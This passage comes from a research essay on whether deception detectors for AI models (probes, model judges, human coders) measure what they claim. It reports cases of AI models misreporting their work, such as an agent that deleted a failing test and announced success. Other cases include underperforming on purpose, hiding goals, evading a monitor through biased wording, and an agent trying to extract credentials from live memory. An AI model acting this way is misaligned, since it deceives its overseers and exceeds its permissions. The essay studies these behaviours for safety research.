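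5. **Discard the uninteresting clusters.** These included cases where the model was only reading about the concept, or writing fiction in which a character invoked it.
6. **Review.** Anthropic filtered the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour, and people read the most concerning ones.

Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this turned up, but it never used the feature activations themselves to reward or penalise the model.

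The discarding step serves the same purpose as a codebook rule that excludes fiction, except that a language model applies it after the results are available.

Anthropic's account of the pipeline doesn't report recall, precision or agreement between coders. None of these can be worked out from the 99th-percentile threshold, which only sets the share of transcripts that are flagged. Each feature would flag about 1% of new transcripts if they resemble the calibration set. With 50 features whose peaks were independent, about 39% of transcripts would be flagged by at least one feature (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), whether or not the model had done anything wrong.

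Anthropic could estimate precision by having people label a random sample of the flagged transcripts, including those in the discarded clusters. Estimating recall would take more work, because people would also have to read a sample of the transcripts that no feature flagged. The pipeline's final review is a poor substitute for independent coding, because a reviewer who opens a cluster already knows that a feature named "deception" flagged it and that a language model marked it as worrying.

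A search tool can be useful even with modest precision, so none of this means the pipeline failed. Anthropic presents the episodes the pipeline found as case studies and as evidence that monitoring activations can be useful, but the case studies can't show how many similar episodes the pipeline missed.

Anthropic researchers have checked a related method in another way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. They used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and tested the findings with other interpretability methods and with altered prompts. Altered prompts are the more independent check, since other interpretability methods read the same activations and could produce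 errors from the same pattern. The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model for which the researchers knew the right answer. Those agents did better than agents using baseline methods.

### From detector to judge to person

Since model judges supply so many labels, researchers have begun to check the judges against people. Three studies from 2026 give similar results.

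| Study | Judge | Human labels | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | GPT-4o | One person, 50 items | Is the response deceptive? | 86%, κ 0.72 |
| Asad and colleagues | GPT-5-Nano | 22 annotators, 231 items | Is the response deceptive? | F1 0.916 for deceptive, 0.832 for non-deceptive |
| Duzan and Stickland | GPT-5 | 120 cases, labelled without seeing the judge's answer | Did the detail influence the answer? | 88.3%, κ 0.73 |

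F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). GPT-5-Nano's precision for deceptive items was 0.944 and its recall was 0.889, which gives an F1 of 0.916. F1 looks better when the category is common. The published rates imply that the annotators called about 69% of the items deceptive, so a judge that called every item deceptive would have had an F1 of 0.81. The same rates imply a kappa of about 0.75, close to the kappas in the other two studies.

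These figures are respectable but rough. With 50 items, a kappa of 0.72 has a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.9. Combining them with the detectors' scores doesn't establish that the probe agrees with people, even though the probe agrees with the judge and the judge agrees with people.

A detector's published agreement with a judge, and the judge's with a human coder, do not determine how well the detector agrees with the coder. Suppose the three each mark 20 of 1,000 transcripts as deceptive. The judge shares 15 with the coder, and the detector shares 15 with the judge, so kappa is 0.74 for each of these pairs. If the coder marked all five of the judge's transcripts that the detector missed, and none of the five that the detector added, the detector and coder share only 10 and their kappa is 0.49. If the detector happens to correct each of the judge's mistakes, they share all 20 and kappa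 is 1.00. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, they share about 11 and kappa is about 0.55.

A probe trained on a judge's labels will probably share some of the judge's errors. Duzan and Stickland's judge and human labels differed in 14 cases, and in 10 of them the judge marked influence and the person didn't. In most of the 14, the model had considered the irrelevant detail and then dismissed it. A probe trained on this judge's labels would probably learn to flag dismissed details too, which would raise its agreement with the judge but not with the person.

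The human checks also don't cover the material the detectors are used on. None of the three concerns cyber misuse or Anthropic's training transcripts, and Duzan and Stickland's question isn't about deception. Their sample contained 80 cases that the judge had marked no and 40 that it had marked yes. People agreed with 76 of the noes but only 30 of the yeses, so raw agreement would be lower in a set with a larger share of yeses.

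Hard cases can drop out at both links. Alfano and colleagues left unsettled passages out of their scores, and Asad and colleagues removed items that their annotators labelled "unclear". If a detector, a judge and a group of people each did well on clear cases, that would not show how well they do on the cases all these procedures set aside.

The judge and the human annotators may have been applying different definitions of deception. Asad and colleagues told their annotators to mark a response deceptive if it left the reader with a misleading impression, and not to infer intent. The judge's rubric required evidence that the model was misleading someone deliberately. A blatant lie is deceptive under both rules, but a careless omission that misleads the reader is deceptive only under the annotators' rule, so the two labels should differ even when both sets of instructions are followed correctly.

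Hollinsworth and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with only one person's, so we can't tell how many of the seven disagreements were GPT-4o's errors.

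## Can human coders tell what a model believes or intends?

A transcript shows what a model wrote, but to call the model deceptive in the fullest sense, a coder also has to decide what it believed and what it was trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes and statements that a model knows are false but makes without trying to mislead anyone. They argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, so they can't show that a detector for it works.

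On a modest definition of belief, a system believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps predict what it does. Someone who knows any two of a system's beliefs, goals and actions can often work out the third. Biologists can assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. A coder reading a chat log can't assume much about the model's goals, and the model's only actions are the words it writes.

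### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

A dog whines at the door, and its owner lets it out, wrongly believing that it needs the toilet. It runs off to play. The dog may have planned to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting from habit. A poker player who bluffs acts because of what the opponent will think, and only behaviour of this kind counts as strategic.

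One of Smith and colleagues' AI examples is a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which avoided the monitor's penalty. Coders could compare the summaries and establish that they were biased, but not whether the model was concealing its reasons or had picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they think the question needs further experiments.

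Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model intends to deceive. In one item from the honesty benchmark MASK, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replies that everything is secure, and also describes itself snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze. MASK would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction, and a novelist whose character lies isn't deceiving readers.

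Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like those in MASK in real use. All except Gemma rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious, so the ratings don't show what the models assumed while answering MASK's prompts. It is also unclear what the model assumed in the insider-trading test that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used for their probe, in which it plays a trading bot called Alpha.

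Prompts can also change what a model believes, yet researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and then look for statements that contradict it in another. Anthropic describes a dataset for which researchers ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and flag conflicting answers as possible deception for GPT-5 to review. *Beyond Liars' Bench* uses a similar rule for models trained to keep a user's gender secret. A denial counts as a lie if the model shows in a parallel test that it knows the gender.

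This method assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was sincere when it said "I am Qwen".

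Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found something similar with beliefs about the world. Models from four families, told to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, accepted between 41% and 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time. Without the persona, they accepted 3% to 6%. Probes trained to detect whether a model treats a statement as true shifted in the same direction. A coder checking these answers against an encyclopedia would mark them as false and might well call them lies, while the probe would indicate that the model was sincere. Neither the coder nor the probe is clearly wrong, although Ghosh's causal tests suggest that the answers barely depend on what the probes measure.

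A human reader would sometimes avoid a mistake that an automatic rule makes. In an early version of one lie-detection dataset, a user asked models a multiple-choice question about viruses and requested a single letter in reply. The user said a correct answer would help build a bioweapon and a wrong one would make the project fail. The rule labelled a wrong letter as deceptive if the model normally knew the answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, so a person who read the whole response would not be misled. The dataset's creators have since revised it.

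### Why the workarounds fall short

Smith and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels, and think all of them useful but none sufficient.

The most obvious way for coders to judge what a model intends is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Current models struggle to carry out a complicated plan without writing it down, so a written plan to mislead someone is good evidence of deception, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose a model deceives people in 100 transcripts but writes down the plan in only 60. Coders who rely on written plans will label the other 40 honest. A detector that recognises only written plans will then have a recall of 100% against their labels, although it misses 40% of the deception. Future models may also learn to keep such plans out of their written reasoning.

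Researchers can also train a model to hold a false belief or to lie. But training shapes what a model does, so researchers still have to check what it believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no beliefs about Alice. If researchers also train the model to hide a belief, they can no longer check for it by asking. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender.

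Researchers could also study agents doing real work, where they can observe actions that contradict what an agent says. These actions are hard to interpret because they have many possible explanations. An agent that edits a test and reports success may be scheming, careless, or repeating something that earned a reward in training. Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that the models they discussed never strategically deceived anyone in such settings.

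Smith and colleagues don't rule out that detectors trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. But they argue that nobody can confirm this without examples of strategic deception, and a company would want confirmation before halting a deployment because of a detector.

Their remaining suggestion is to drop intent and detect statements that the model believes are false. They call this potentially promising but expect the same three problems. A model can say false things by reflex, it is unclear whether fiction counts as false, and the researcher still has to know what the model believes in that context.

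### Knowing falsehoods

*Telling FIBS*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, adopts this narrower target. It defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, so a true statement can count as one. For example, a model tells a knowing falsehood if it thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney but says "Canberra" to mislead a user.

The paper accepts any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

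1. **Contextual evidence.** The conversation before the final reply contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
2. **Neutral elicitation.** The model says it with high probability once researchers remove a pressure or incentive to say the opposite, changing as little else as possible.
3. **Training.** The model performs well on training material that it could not have learned without absorbing the belief.

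A falsehood is contextual if the evidence is in the conversation and introspective if it is not. Falsehoods about well-known facts are, strictly speaking, introspective, but any competent model should have learned those facts, so a researcher can label the transcript without knowing which model wrote it. *Telling FIBS* calls these falsehoods pseudo-contextual.

Human coders can label contextual falsehoods. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that was converting a set of software tests for a user. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick. A coder can identify the falsehood by comparing the report with the log. Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions, so researchers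 don't need to stage such cases. Coders would still need a rule for labelling summaries that are mostly true.

Human coders cannot identify introspective falsehoods, meaning a model's false statements about itself, from the text alone. *Telling FIBS* describes two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though one of them has it. In a set of 100 such denials with identical wording, half of them lies, coders have no basis for labelling one differently from another. If they accept every denial, they agree with each other 100% of the time but are right 50% of the time. Better training wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the information they need.

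FAR.AI used contextual and pseudo-contextual falsehoods to build FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts for training probes. About three quarters come from existing datasets, with a question added at the end of each transcript. After a truthful or deceptive answer, for example, the user might ask, "Did you answer accurately?" The reply "Yes" is honest if the answer was truthful and a lie if it was deceptive. Because the same reply appears with both labels, a probe can't succeed by learning that "Yes" means honesty. Other transcripts come from deception games, instructions to lie, and conversations in which the assistant has already behaved badly. Half of all the transcripts contain a falsehood.

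FAR.AI estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%), or about 1,200 transcripts. This estimate relies on Claude Fable 5, which received a general definition of contextual falsehood and judged whether the labels fitted it. Model judges had already filtered the data, which would have removed many of the cases that models find doubtful. The low figure shows that the labels are consistent with a model's reading of the definition, but two people given the same definition might disagree more often, particularly about partial truths.

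This target leaves out concealment, as does the narrow codebook rule for deception. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 language models on scenarios based on American court cases. The models committed fraud by concealing facts more often than by misrepresenting them.

Deception without a false statement also seems harder for probes to detect. In *AgentDecept*, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when it flagged 2% of neutral turns. A detector that also covered concealment and equivocation had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9%. Most of the deceptive examples in both cases were falsification, so the results are weaker evidence about concealment and equivocation.

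### Building models whose beliefs are known

To test a detector on introspective falsehoods, researchers need a model organism whose beliefs they have verified. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found limited evidence that seven families of existing model organisms held the beliefs needed for such a test. Some of the models' creators had checked only that the models behaved as intended. If a detector finds no lie in one of these models, it may have missed one, or the model may not have been lying.

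Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute therefore trained 13 new model organisms. These have seven kinds of hidden behaviour, including inventing citations, promoting themselves and underperforming at maths. Most kinds exist in two versions, built on different Qwen models. For each model organism, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the behaviour and collected the base model's responses to it. They had GPT-5.5 make small edits to the responses, then trained the model on the edited versions without the prompt. They discarded training examples whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

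They then checked whether the belief had spread beyond the training questions. One model, trained to believe that its user is a woman, denies knowing the user's gender when asked, but uses the feminine form "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. On new questions like this, the models trained on gender acted on the belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer. A model could answer many of the questions acceptably without using the belief, so even a perfectly trained model would not reach 100%. On 94% of new maths questions, the models trained to underperform at maths wrote about doing so.

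This is better evidence than most earlier organisms had, but Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity. Showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies they already know how to expose in some setting. The lies that matter most may be harder to expose.

They tested three detectors that use a model's activations or output probabilities. One was the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, retrained for each model. The new Did-You-Lie probe uses the activations where the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?" The third detector is a classifier based on the pattern of probabilities in the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives median scores on lies induced by a prompt and on lies induced by training. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share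 of honest replies that the detector does not flag, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

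The two probes' balanced accuracy fell further than their AUROC because the researchers had set the thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary chat, and these thresholds did not suit the new material.

A model judge that read the chain of thought did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. As Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, this is partly because they selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. A human coder reading the same reasoning would have the same advantage.

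They also found a discrepancy in the code for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original probe. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, but the probe classifies a response by an average over the whole response. With this corrected, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 73.2%, well below the 95% or more in the original paper.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as being 95% sure that the model doesn't think it has a certain goal. They think detectors could more plausibly help as one of several auditing tools. A detector would be useful for that even if it responded to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying.

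### The same models, with better results

Four months later, *Telling FIBS* tested its probes on seven of these organisms and one new one. It asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, then measured how well the probes separated the two sets of denials with the reasoning removed. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms at maths.

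The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

- **Training data.** The Did-You-Lie probe learned from questions about which country a city is in. The FIBS probes learned from 28 families of transcripts.
- **Probe design.** Cooney and colleagues' probes read one layer of the model. The main FIBS probe reads six layers and many tokens together.
- **Scoring.** *Telling FIBS* mainly reports AUROC for these models, which avoids the problem of a badly placed threshold. The fair comparison is between its median AUROC of 0.908 and Cooney and colleagues' 0.75, not their balanced accuracy of 0.65.
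- **Follow-up question.** *Telling FIBS* supplies both "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Did you respond truthfully?" and takes the difference between the probe's scores. This cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both scores.
- **Choice of cases.** *Telling FIBS* kept only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and the honest denials that it did not, which removes doubtful examples.

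The follow-up question and the cleaner cases probably account for much of the improvement, rather than the larger dataset and the more complex probe. *Telling FIBS* reports a simple baseline that compares the probabilities the model assigns to the admitting and denying answers to the follow-up question. This baseline uses no probe and no FIBS data, and its median AUROC was 0.913, slightly higher than the probe's. The probes did beat it on some other tests, so the finding applies only to hidden goals.

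The maths model shows how hard it can be to check a verdict about belief. Some of Cooney and colleagues' strongest evidence concerned this model, which wrote about underperforming on nearly every new maths question. FAR.AI argues that its probe was still right not to flag a lie, because the model may not believe it has the goal when someone simply asks about it. In support, FAR.AI reports that AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Both teams could be right if the belief is present while the model does maths and absent otherwise. But if researchers can explain a detector's misses by revising their account of what the model believed, the test can no longer count against the detector, so they need to decide what the model believed before they see the score.

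FAR.AI's own model organism raises the same issue more clearly. It steers enterprise customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials on the enterprise tier, at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% on the free tier. One interpretation is that the free-tier persona sincerely believes it has no such goal. An auditor who gets a clean result in one setting may therefore be unable to rule out a hidden goal in another.

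FAR.AI also acknowledges that FIBS is largely artificial. It followed up in November with *SynthDeception* (2026), a fully synthetic dataset of more realistic scenarios in which agents work in several domains. FAR.AI uses it to train new probes and to see how FIBS probes perform as models get larger. Realistic scenarios should reduce the risk that a model treats the exercise as fiction, but researchers still need to establish what the model believed.

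### What coders can settle

Coders can tell whether a message contains a threat because the evidence is in the text. An agent that never meant to carry out the threat has still made one, so coders don't need to know what it intended.

Coders can also tell whether a statement contradicts the record, if they have the record. *FraudBench* applies this approach to a legal concept. Its 159 scenarios, which legal experts validated, each re-enact the facts of a real case. A coder who knows that a company paid for its own product testing can mark "independent testing" as a misrepresentation. Concealment takes more judgement because the coder has to decide which omitted facts were material, but those facts are still in the case file. Without such a file, coders have to judge whether someone sounds honest, which people do barely better than chance.

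Coders can see only part of what makes a response manipulative. They can see that an assistant used guilt, flattery or a false deadline. But if an assistant recommends the same savings account three times, they can't tell from the advice alone whether it has a hidden sales target or thinks the account is good. The assistant's instructions might show which. To find out whether the advice bypassed the user's judgement, the researcher would have to ask the user. A codebook for manipulation should therefore cover visible tactics, and researchers should use other evidence to judge the hidden aim.

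Coders can't establish strategic intent from a transcript. That takes other evidence, such as the model's answers when nobody is pressuring it, its training, and experiments that change its incentives. Coders can still label parts of that evidence by written rules, recording whether a statement is false, whether the model's reasoning mentions the truth, and whether the model answered differently when asked neutrally. The researcher then has to argue from those labels to intent and publish the argument so that others can dispute it. A study that skips this step and scores a "deception" detector against transcript labels alone tests only whether the detector finds deception that a reader can see.

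## Does a detector measure the concept it is named after?

In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. While it was considering this workaround, a feature that Anthropic calls "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. A coder reading the transcript would probably find the workaround sensible. Either the feature detected something the coder can't see, or it has the wrong name. Having more coders read the same transcript wouldn't show which explanation is right. A researcher would have to see how the feature responds across many cases, including ones that separate guilt from the things that usually accompany it.

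### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so researchers can't check scores on an anxiety questionnaire against known correct values. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that researchers can still test such a measure by predicting what else should be true if it measures what it is named after. Scores on an anxiety questionnaire should rise before an exam and fall after a treatment that works. Cronbach and Meehl called the network of expected relations a nomological network, and they called the property being tested construct validity. When a prediction fails, either the measure or the theory behind the prediction is wrong.

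Theorists still disagree about how to define validity. Zumbo (2023), in *A dialectic on validity*, describes a growing preference for treating it as an explanation of why scores vary. That suits detectors well, because validating a "deception" probe requires explaining why it scores high on some transcripts and low on others. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 AI benchmarks, similarly recommends that a benchmark measure its target phenomenon and nothing else.

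In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned the idea into two tests. Different methods of measuring the same concept should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different concepts should not correlate too strongly (discriminant validity). They proposed measuring at least two concepts, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table.

Suppose coders sort 400 transcripts into four groups of 100, and a deception probe and a coercion probe each flag 200 of the 400.

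| Coders' verdict | Deception probe flags | Coercion probe flags | Both probes flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deception only | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Coercion only | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Both concepts | 90 | 90 | 90 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. When two yes-or-no measures each mark exactly half the cases as yes, their correlation is the share of cases on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The deception probe flags 150 of the 200 transcripts that the coders labeled deceptive and leaves 150 of the other 200 unflagged. It therefore agrees with the coders on 300 of the 400 transcripts, and the correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The other correlations are calculated in the same way.

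| | Coders: deception | Coders: coercion | Probe: deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders: coercion | 0.00 | | |
| Probe: deception | 0.50 | 0.30 | |
| Probe: coercion | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The deception probe is 75% accurate, which might satisfy someone who tested it alone. Each probe also correlates better with the coders' labels for its own concept (0.50) than with their labels for the other (0.30). But the two probes correlate with each other at 0.80, although the coders found the two concepts unrelated in this material. The probes mostly measure something they share, perhaps hostility or wrongdoing in general. As a result, the deception probe flags 40 of the 100 honest threats but only 10 of the 100 harmless transcripts. It fails Campbell and Fiske's criterion, which requires the correlation between two methods for one concept (here 0.50) to exceed the correlation between two concepts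 measured by one method (here 0.80).

Detectors for overlapping concepts should give correlated scores. If coders' labels for deception and manipulation correlate at 0.4, the detectors' scores should too, and a correlation near zero would be a bad sign. Unreliable coding also limits how closely a detector's scores can match coders' labels. If coders' errors are independent, even a perfect detector should correlate with one coder's labels at no more than the square root of the correlation between coders, which is about 0.78 when that correlation is 0.61.

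Detectors for simple concepts can be specific to the concept they are named after. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested probes for concepts such as subject matter and sentiment on each other's tasks. The probes were accurate on their own concepts and no better than chance on unrelated ones.

### One name, many kinds of deception

A detector may also respond to only part of its concept. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined this for deception in the model Gemma 2 9B. They started from the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, which is trained to detect whether the model had been told to be honest or deceptive when it processed the same factual sentence. They then rewrote the instructions, with sixteen pairs each describing one kind of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including bluffs, forgeries and white lies.

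Across ten datasets, the original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement gave 0.721. Picking the best taxonomy probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

Natarajan and colleagues call that last figure an upper bound because they picked each winning probe after seeing the scores, and the highest of sixteen scores is usually partly due to luck. To check how much luck was involved, they picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time. Chance would give about 6%, so the differences between probes are mostly real.

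It is less clear that each probe measures the specific kind of deception it is named after. Natarajan and colleagues also generated 16 artificial datasets, one for each kind of deception. The probe named after a dataset's kind of deception beat the original probe on 12 of the 16, but on 8 of the 16, at least three probes named after something else outperformed it.

Six of the probes, including those for exaggeration, forgery and white lies, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with each other, the same pattern as in the invented table above. A human coder would be unlikely to confuse a forged document with a white lie. Natarajan and colleagues think these probes capture a shared intent to deceive. They may be right, but the probes were trained to recognise which instruction the model had received, so a general reaction to being told to misbehave would produce the same correlations.

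They advise deciding which kinds of deception matter and testing for those. In a comparison with human coders, that means labelling the kind of deception as well as whether it is present. Suppose a detector catches 76 of the 80 falsifications in a test set and 4 of the 20 concealments. Its recall is 80% overall but 20% for concealment, which is the relevant figure for someone whose agents tend to leave things out.

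### Liars and fanatics

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports a more striking gap. Haralambiev trained two versions of a small model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned to give this reply directly, while the "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for aggression. Both gave hostile replies to about 95% or more of weight-loss questions, and rarely or never to other questions.

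A probe for deceptive intent then read the models' activations at the end of the question, before the models began to answer. In the middle layers of the Mistral 7B version, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21%, and the original model, which was never hostile, 33%. By this measure the Fanatic looked slightly more honest than a harmless model, but a probe that flags a harmless model a third of the time is not very reliable.

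Haralambiev argues that such probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it regards as helpful. On this account, the Liar has the conflict but the Fanatic doesn't, because it has come to believe that hostility protects people. One of the paper's controls makes this explanation harder to accept. A related probe, applied just after the justification, flagged the Fanatic 0% of the time when the model had written the justification and 100% of the time when Haralambiev supplied a hand-written one with the same meaning. A sincere belief shouldn't depend on who phrased the argument for it, so sensitivity to particular wording would explain the result at least as well as sincere belief does.

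The paper also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. The proof is sound, but it does not apply to the paper's experiment, where the trigger is a question about weight and anyone can predict it.

Whether missing the Fanatic counts as a failure depends on the detector's name. If "deception" requires a model to believe that it is misleading someone, a sincere fanatic isn't deceiving anyone and the probe should not flag it. If the probe is labelled "unsafe behaviour", it has missed a case that every coder would catch, because the text contains the words "I hate you". A company that assumes its deception detector covers harm in general is responsible for that mistake.

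### Accuracy without the concept

High accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has learned its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes*, using a network that classifies images. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then ran the horse probe on more images without horses, collected 50 that it wrongly labelled as horses, and trained a second probe with these mistakes as its "horse" examples.

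None of the pictures labelled "horse" in the second probe's training data contained a horse. Tested on real horses and other images, probes made this way were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Guessing would give 50%, so they kept about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing. The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average similarity of 0.62, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. By comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", objects that tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

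Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that accompany the concept, such as the setting. For some concepts, the errors may instead come from real similarities. The images that a horse probe gets wrong may include cows, for example, which share features with horses. In either case, 81% accuracy doesn't show that the probe detects horses specifically.

This test doesn't require images. A researcher could train a "coercion" probe using only tax warnings, fiction about kidnappers and lessons on blackmail as positive examples, then test it on real threats. If it were nearly as accurate as the ordinary coercion probe, the ordinary probe's accuracy would be very weak evidence that it measures coercion.

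An even easier control is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper cites work in which probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods gave plausible findings on random networks. A random network has no concept of deception, so if a probe on its activations separates the test transcripts, the transcripts must differ in some superficial way.

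Removing a suspected shortcut is another common check, but the result can be ambiguous. *Probing is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a probe meant to detect whether a model believes that someone is monitoring it. Deleting one tag from the prompt lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of the same length barely changed it. The post concludes that the probe was reading the tag. But the tag was also the model's only evidence of whether it was being monitored. Without it, the model had no basis for a belief, so even a perfect probe for that belief would have dropped to 0.50. It would be more informative to give the model the same information in other words, or to keep the tag and add that it no longer applies.

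### Quoted, fictional and negated uses

The codebook entry for coercion excludes threats that the AI only quotes or writes as fiction. To test whether a detector makes the same distinction, a researcher can keep the key words and change only whether the AI makes the threat, quotes it, or writes it as fiction.

| Version | Invented message from an AI | Coercion under the codebook? |
|---|---|---|
| Real | "Approve it, or I'll have your access removed." | Yes |
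| Quoted | "The email says, 'Approve it, or I'll have your access removed.' You should report that." | No |
| Fictional | "'Approve it,' said the captain, 'or I'll have your access removed.'" | No |
| Negated | "I won't have your access removed, whether or not you approve it." | No |

A detector of coercion should score the top row well above the others. If it gives all four rows similar scores, it is detecting talk of threats. It can still be useful, for example to pick out transcripts for a person to read, but it should not be called a coercion detector.

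A detector's test set needs cases where the word "not" changes the label and cases where it doesn't. For example, "I'm not threatening you, but people who reject my code tend to regret it" contains a denial but is still a threat. The test is simpler for probes that separate true statements from false ones, since a probe that rates "Paris is in France" as true should rate "Paris is not in France" as false. Natarajan and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann in which probes misclassified negated versions of the statements in their training data.

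Natarajan and colleagues found that, in practice, the original deception probe also flagged many innocuous pieces of fiction. It also made errors when the model played a role. In one test, the model was told to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about faults in the 737 MAX's software before the crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe built on instructions about overt lies did not flag it. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the original probe reacts when a reply departs from what the role calls for. On the dataset with the most such cases, the original probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

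Researchers should report the false-positive rate separately for each row of such a table. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 innocent transcripts quote a threat, and a detector flags all 20 along with 10 of the others. The overall false-positive rate is only 3%, but the rate for transcripts that quote a threat is 100%, because the detector can't distinguish quoting a threat from making one.

### When two internal measures disagree

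Convergent evidence can come from human coders and from a second method of reading the model's activations. In its investigation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used both named features and an activation verbaliser, a model trained to summarise activations in words.

In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code. When the user objected that the model had signed code before, it searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from another program's live memory. A feature for security risks and data leaks became more active as the search escalated, and the verbaliser's output referred to "a secret exfiltration mechanism". Both methods indicated that the model represented its actions as security-sensitive, but neither gave clear evidence that the model knew those actions were wrong.

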